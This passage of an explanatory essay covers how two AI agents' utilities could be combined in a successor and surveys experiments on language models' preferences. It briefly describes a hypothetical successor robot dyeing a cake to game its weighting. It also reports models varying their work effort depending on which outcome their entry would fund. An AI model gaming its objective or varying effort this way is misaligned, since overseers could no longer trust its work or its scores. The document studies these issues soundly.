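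For instance, suppose two forecasters disagree about tomorrow's temperature. We could divide the thermometer's scale into thousands of thin stripes and colour them alternately black and white. If neither forecaster's probabilities jump sharply from one temperature to the next, both will think there is an almost exactly 50% chance that the temperature lands on a black stripe. As the stripes get thinner, the remaining disagreement shrinks towards zero.

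Pivato and Tchouante prove that respecting unanimous preferences in this limit is enough to make the successor's utility function a weighted sum, but their result doesn't constrain its beliefs. This helps with a merger because A and B could agree on weights first and look separately for the best way to combine their evidence. But the result doesn't provide a solution if they never agree on the evidence.

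Another condition, due to Danan and colleagues, applies only when the agents' tastes don't conflict over the outcomes at stake. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, report that it also leads to a weighted sum of utilities. The condition requires the successor's beliefs to be some mixture of the agents' beliefs. With Alice and Bob, the successor's probability of red could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

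### Moving the disagreement into the utilities

Alice and Bob can keep both the bet and a fixed weighted sum if they rewrite their disagreement about probability as a disagreement about value. They can choose any prior Q that gives a positive probability to every state either of them considers possible. They then multiply each agent's utility in each state by the probability that agent gives the state, divided by the probability Q gives it. The expected value of this adjusted utility under Q equals the agent's original expected utility, because Q's probabilities cancel out.

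Let Q give red and green a 50% chance each. If the cake is red, we multiply Alice's utilities by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and Bob's by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If it is green, we multiply Alice's by 0.2 and Bob's by 1.8.

| Colour | Division | Alice's adjusted utility | Bob's adjusted utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | All to Alice | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Red | Half each | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Red | All to Bob | 0 | 6 | 6 |
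| Green | All to Alice | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Green | Half each | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Green | All to Bob | 0 | 54 | 54 |

A robot that maximises the plain sum gives the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Under Q, Alice's expected adjusted utility is 0.5 × 54 = 27, the same as before. The weights stay equal because the factors of 1.8 and 0.2 already include the 9 to 1 ratio that Critch's rule would produce.

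This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume that the value of an outcome to the successor doesn't depend on the state of the world. The adjusted robot violates that assumption because it values Alice eating the cake at 54 if the cake is red and 6 if it is green. Pivato and Tchouante say that approaches which keep the full Pareto condition lose collective rationality, because the group no longer maximises subjective expected utility in Savage's sense. The loss seems tolerable for a merger, since the robot still follows the best plan for an ordinary decision problem, the one with the hidden coin.

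The choice of Q is arbitrary. If Q gave red a 70% chance, the factors would change but the robot's choices would not. So we can't treat Q as the robot's opinion about the cake, and adopting Q doesn't resolve Alice and Bob's disagreement.

The adjustment must also depend on something the robot cannot change. Suppose Alice's weight is 0.6, Bob's is 0.4, and the factors depend on the cake's colour when the robot serves it. A green cake is then worth at most 0.4 × 54 = 21.6 to the robot. If it dyed the cake red and gave it to Alice, it would score 0.6 × 54 = 32.4. To prevent this, the factors should depend on the colour the cake had before the robot could touch it. Critch's rule already prevents this because it uses the probability of each observation given the robot's own actions. Alice and Bob would both expect a cake to look red after the robot had dyed it, so the new colour would not shift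 the weights.

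## How much survives when the agents are not exact expected-utility maximisers?

Even when A and B agree about every probability, Harsanyi's theorem relies on strong assumptions. A and B must be able to compare every pair of lotteries, their preferences must satisfy continuity, and their successor must respect every preference they share. The theorem also leaves out time, although most agents care when things happen. We can relax these assumptions one at a time and see what replaces the single weighted sum.

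### When an agent has no opinion

In the first example, A was indifferent between Split and a lottery with a 60% chance of Telescopes and a 40% chance of Archive. Suppose instead that A prefers Split when the chance of Telescopes is below 50%, prefers the lottery when it is above 70%, and has no opinion in between. This differs from indifference, because if A were indifferent at 60%, raising the chance to 61% would make it prefer the lottery, whereas here it would still have no opinion.

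A set of utility functions can represent these preferences. Every function in A's set gives Telescopes 1 and Archive 0, but the value of Split ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 across the set. A finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The set might also describe what B knows about A, if A has a definite value for Split and B has only narrowed it down to that range.

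Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both the agents and the successor to have such sets of utility functions. They prove that if the successor shares every weak preference that the agents share, each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each agent's set, with no negative weights. The proof needs a technical condition, which holds whenever each agent can be described by finitely many functions. The two functions that value Split at 0.5 and 0.7 are enough to describe A. If the successor only has to be indifferent where all the agents are, the sum may add one of A's functions and subtract another.

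Different functions in the successor's set can use different weights, so the successor may have no single rate for trading A's goal against B's. Its preferences can also be more complete than those of its makers. For example, it could keep only the function of A's that assigns Split a value of 0.5, combine it with B's, and become an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

That freedom can produce odd choices. Suppose A's weight is four times B's, and B's utilities are the same as before. The successor must choose between Split and a lottery with a 60% chance of Telescopes and a 40% chance of Archive. Split scores 4 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.7 and the lottery scores 4 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.8, so the successor chooses the lottery. But B prefers Split and A has no opinion, so neither thinks the lottery is at least as good as Split. The usual Pareto condition still allows the choice because A and B do not share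 a preference.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition that forbids this. If no agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, the successor must not either. They assume that some outcome is better than another according to every function of every agent, as Split is better than Standoff here. They then prove that, however one function is picked from each agent, the successor's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions. The successor in the example must also keep the function in which Split is worth 0.7 to A. Under that function, Split scores 3.5 and the lottery still scores 2.8, so the successor no longer finds the lottery at least as good as Split.

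The new condition also preserves agreement between A and B. If both have the same set of functions, the two conditions together require the successor to have that set too. Danan and colleagues' condition alone would let the successor discard most of those functions.

The drawback is that the successor inherits A's indecision. When the possible outcomes are Telescopes, Archive, Split and Standoff, the only fully decided successor that satisfies Kurata and Nakamura's condition has B's preferences and gives A no weight. A successor that gives A any weight must be undecided about some lotteries, so its makers need to specify what it should do when it faces them.

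### A successor that almost respects shared preferences

A and B might build a successor that slightly violates the Pareto condition. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the successor's utility is still close to a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose that whenever A and B both find one lottery at least as good as another, the successor values it at most ε less than the other. Then some weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, with non-negative weights and an added constant, differs from the successor's utility by at most ε/2 for every lottery.

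The four outcomes from the proof by hand show where the half comes from. With weights of 2 and 1, Duplicate should be worth 1.1 to the successor. Suppose an error in the successor's construction raises this to 1.3.

| Outcome | Successor's utility | 2u_A + u_B + 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | 2 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Archive | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Wreck | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Duplicate | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.1 |

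A and B are indifferent between Duplicate and the lottery with the same utility vector, which the successor values at 1.1. The successor's largest violation of their shared indifference is here, where its values for the two differ by 0.2. Without the constant, the weighted sum would match the successor's values for three outcomes and miss Duplicate by 0.2. Adding 0.1 reduces the largest error to 0.1, the same at every outcome. Nascimento proves that with finitely many outcomes the smallest possible distance is exactly half the largest violation, so no other weighted sum comes closer.

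The successor can therefore rank two options differently from the weighted sum only if their scores differ by 0.2 or less. This rules out large mistakes, but the successor could still make many small ones.

The violation ε should be judged relative to the range of the successor's utilities, which is 2 in the original example, because ε depends on their scale. Multiplying those utilities by ten would raise the violation to 2 and the range to 20. Nascimento describes a case with three outcomes in which one agent wants the first and the other wants to avoid it, but neither cares which of the other two happens. If the successor values the outcomes at 0, 0.75 and 1, its violation is 0.25, so it is within 0.125 of a weighted sum. If it values them at 0, 0 and 1, the violation is as large as the whole range. The bound is then useless, because a goal that treats all three outcomes alike would be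 just as close to the successor's utilities.

Nascimento still assumes that the agents and the successor maximise expected utility exactly. The result covers a successor with slightly wrong values, but not one that handles risk in a slightly wrong way.

### Without continuity

If the successor may violate continuity, it can use B's utility only to break ties, and then no weighted sum of ordinary numbers represents it. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep the sum by letting utilities be lists of numbers. For this successor, the weights are lists too:

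u₀ = (1, 0) u_A + (0, 1) u_B = (u_A, u_B)

The successor compares the first entries and looks at the second only if the first are equal. It prefers Telescopes (1, 0) to Split (0.6, 0.7) because Telescopes has the higher first entry. It prefers Archive (0, 1) to Wreck (0, 0) because their first entries are equal and Archive has the higher second entry.

The theorem does not require completeness either. In one example, a person finds fame and love only roughly comparable. They do not rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but they prefer two units of either to one unit of the other. Money matters to them only when the options are equal in fame and love. Three numbers and a suitable rule for comparing them can represent these preferences.

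McCarthy and colleagues require the agents and the successor to satisfy independence. The successor must also satisfy strong Pareto and, roughly, be unable to compare two lotteries if one agent cannot compare them and the others are indifferent. Its utility is then a sum of the agents' utilities, after a linear rule has converted each agent's list of numbers into a common form. The sum does not depend on continuity and completeness, which only ensure that the utilities being added are ordinary numbers. It depends much more on independence, which is also the axiom that people dispute when they defend coin flips.

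### Different discount rates

Suppose A wants its results soon and B is more patient. They then have different discount factors, where an agent's discount factor is the number by which it multiplies a benefit for each step of delay. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies an agent that combines objectives with different discount factors. Its example is someone torn between work and play, but the same numbers can be applied to A and B.

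At each of three dates, the successor can survey the sky or sequence genomes. A survey is worth 0.5 to A at the time, and A's discount factor is 0.5. Sequencing is worth 0.3 to B, and B's discount factor is 0.9. The two systems have equal weights. At date 0, the options look like this:

| Date | Survey | Sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The best plan is to survey once and then sequence twice. But if discounting restarts at each date, then at date 1 a survey is again worth 0.5 and sequencing 0.3, so the successor surveys. It does the same at date 2. B therefore gets nothing, although the plan it agreed to was worth 0.27 + 0.243 = 0.513 to it.

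In Pitis's version, the agent chooses between work and play every day, forever. Playing once and then working forever scores 3.2, always working scores 3, and always playing scores 1. If discounting restarts every day, the agent always plans to play today and start work tomorrow, so it always plays and scores 1.

To keep to the plan, the successor can multiply each system's weight by its discount factor at every step. At date 1 the weights are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so a survey scores 0.25 and sequencing 0.27, as in the original plan. At date 2 the weights are 0.25 and 0.81. B's weight grows by a factor of 1.8 relative to A's at each step, and after ten steps it is about 357 times as large. In the long run, the successor works almost entirely for B, the patient system. A has little reason to object when it signs the deal, because it hardly cares about those later dates. As with Critch's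 rule for different beliefs, both systems want this shift in weights beforehand.

Pitis proves that this kind of adjustment is unavoidable. He assumes that, whatever the agents' discount factors, the successor maximises expected utility, respects shared indifference, keeps to its plans and gives every agent some weight. If its preferences depended only on the current state of the world, its own discount factor would have to equal both A's and B's, which is impossible when they differ. Its rewards must therefore depend on what has already happened, which makes them *non-Markovian*. Storing one running number per agent is enough for this, and when the discount factors are constant, as they are here, it is enough to track the time elapsed.

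Harsanyi's theorem still holds at date 0, when the successor maximises a fixed weighted sum of A's and B's utilities for whole plans. The weights change only if we measure those utilities again at each later date.

Pitis is uneasy about a successor that keeps perfectly to its plans, because the preferences held at the first date then control everything that follows. He suggests letting old weights fade gradually. In a simulation where preferences change over ten steps, a slow fade gives the first planner 3.198 of a possible 3.2 and still lets the later preferences take over eventually. That would suit A and B if they continued to exist and change their minds, but if they shut down after the merger, they have no later preferences for the successor to take into account.

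### Does the threat of exploitation produce expected-utility maximisers?

All these results assume that A and B have fairly orderly preferences. The usual reason for expecting this of a capable AI is that agents with disorderly preferences can be exploited. If A preferred Telescopes to Split, Split to Archive and Archive to Telescopes, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and bring it back to where it started. Violating the other axioms supposedly exposes an agent to similar losses. Training and competition should eliminate agents that suffer these losses, so the survivors should act as if they maximised expected utility.

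In a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem shows that an agent will lose out if it breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only what follows if an agent obeys them. Thornley's main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences.

Suppose the undecided version of A holds a lottery with a 60% chance of Telescopes and a 40% chance of Archive. A trader offers Split in exchange, and A accepts because it has no opinion between the two. The trader then offers a 55% chance of Telescopes in exchange for Split, and A accepts again for the same reason. It now has a worse lottery than the one it started with. A can avoid this loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, and its preferences can stay incomplete.

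In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales splits the argument into two claims, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and that avoiding exploitation requires acting like an expected-utility maximiser. He concludes that the argument fails. Even without Thornley's counterexample, an agent will meet only some of the traps we can imagine. Competition puts pressure on an agent to fix weaknesses that someone actually profits from, but little pressure on it to have consistent preferences about lotteries that nobody will ever offer. Harsanyi's theorem relies on such lotteries. The proof by hand compared Duplicate with a lottery over the other three outcomes, a choice that A would be unlikely to face.

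These criticisms seem right, but they show only that capable AIs need not maximise expected utility. Experiments are needed to find out whether such AIs come close to doing so.

### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each question several times and in both orders. To allow for inconsistent answers, they fitted a utility function in which each outcome's value is a bell curve instead of a single number.

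Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately.

But these utilities come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, not from the lotteries we used to measure A's, so they may not average correctly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about lotteries too, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank when the researchers described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities. When the questions were open-ended instead of a choice between two options, the largest models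 named their highest-utility outcome just over 60% of the time.

One of their results makes the problem of discounting worse. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its plans even on its own. For example, if it divides each sum by one plus the number of months of delay, it prefers $140 in eleven months to $100 in ten. Ten months later, it prefers $100 immediately to $140 in a month. This violates Pitis's assumption that each original agent keeps to its own plans.

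*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) reported a test in which 20 models from ten providers had to start on whichever task they chose, rather than only state a preference. Each model made 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 between pieces of professional work. More capable models again made cyclical choices less often. For the questions, the correlation between a model's capability score and its rate of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

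Some models, however, tended to choose the option in a particular position, first or second, which can create cycles by itself. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that did this most, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and by another common measure it was no longer distinguishable from chance. For professional tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the figures that include every model because they consider a position-biased model incoherent whatever the cause. But the cause would matter to a merging partner, since asking each question in both orders can correct for position bias but cannot remove a genuine cycle. Models more capable than the best ones tested, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are now available, so the trend may have continued.

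A lack of cycles shows only that preferences are transitive. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and certain sums almost exactly by expected value.

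The same model strongly preferred a gamble with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds, even though the question gave it no reason to think the unknown odds were worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it conflicts with Savage's version of expected utility. Danan and colleagues point out that if agents are averse to ambiguity, Harsanyi-style aggregation can be impossible even when they share beliefs. Prompts also had large effects. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled. It is hard to say which of these preferences a merger should use.

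### What a good fit does not show

A utility function can predict a model's choices without motivating anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The fits predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low.

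Judges who could not see the prompts preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were urged to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work. The prize also had some effect, because the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Judges preferred that work to work done for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time.

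Perhaps the models did not believe that anyone would fund the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict what donation advice they gave and which requests they refused. So the fitted utilities may guide what a model picks or recommends but not how hard it works. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy a model's goal into a successor, because a successor that pursued the fitted function with full effort would be doing something the original model never did.

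The results also depend on which questions are asked. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as checks on a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. Passing every test would not make a goal worth adopting, because a model can satisfy all the axioms with terrible beliefs and values, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out.

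Many AI systems would enter a merger on behalf of a person or a company, so each would bring an estimate of someone else's utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to quantify a user's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, for example by estimating how much the user would pay. The answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to reproduce. A weighted sum built from such estimates would depend on which questions were used to produce them.
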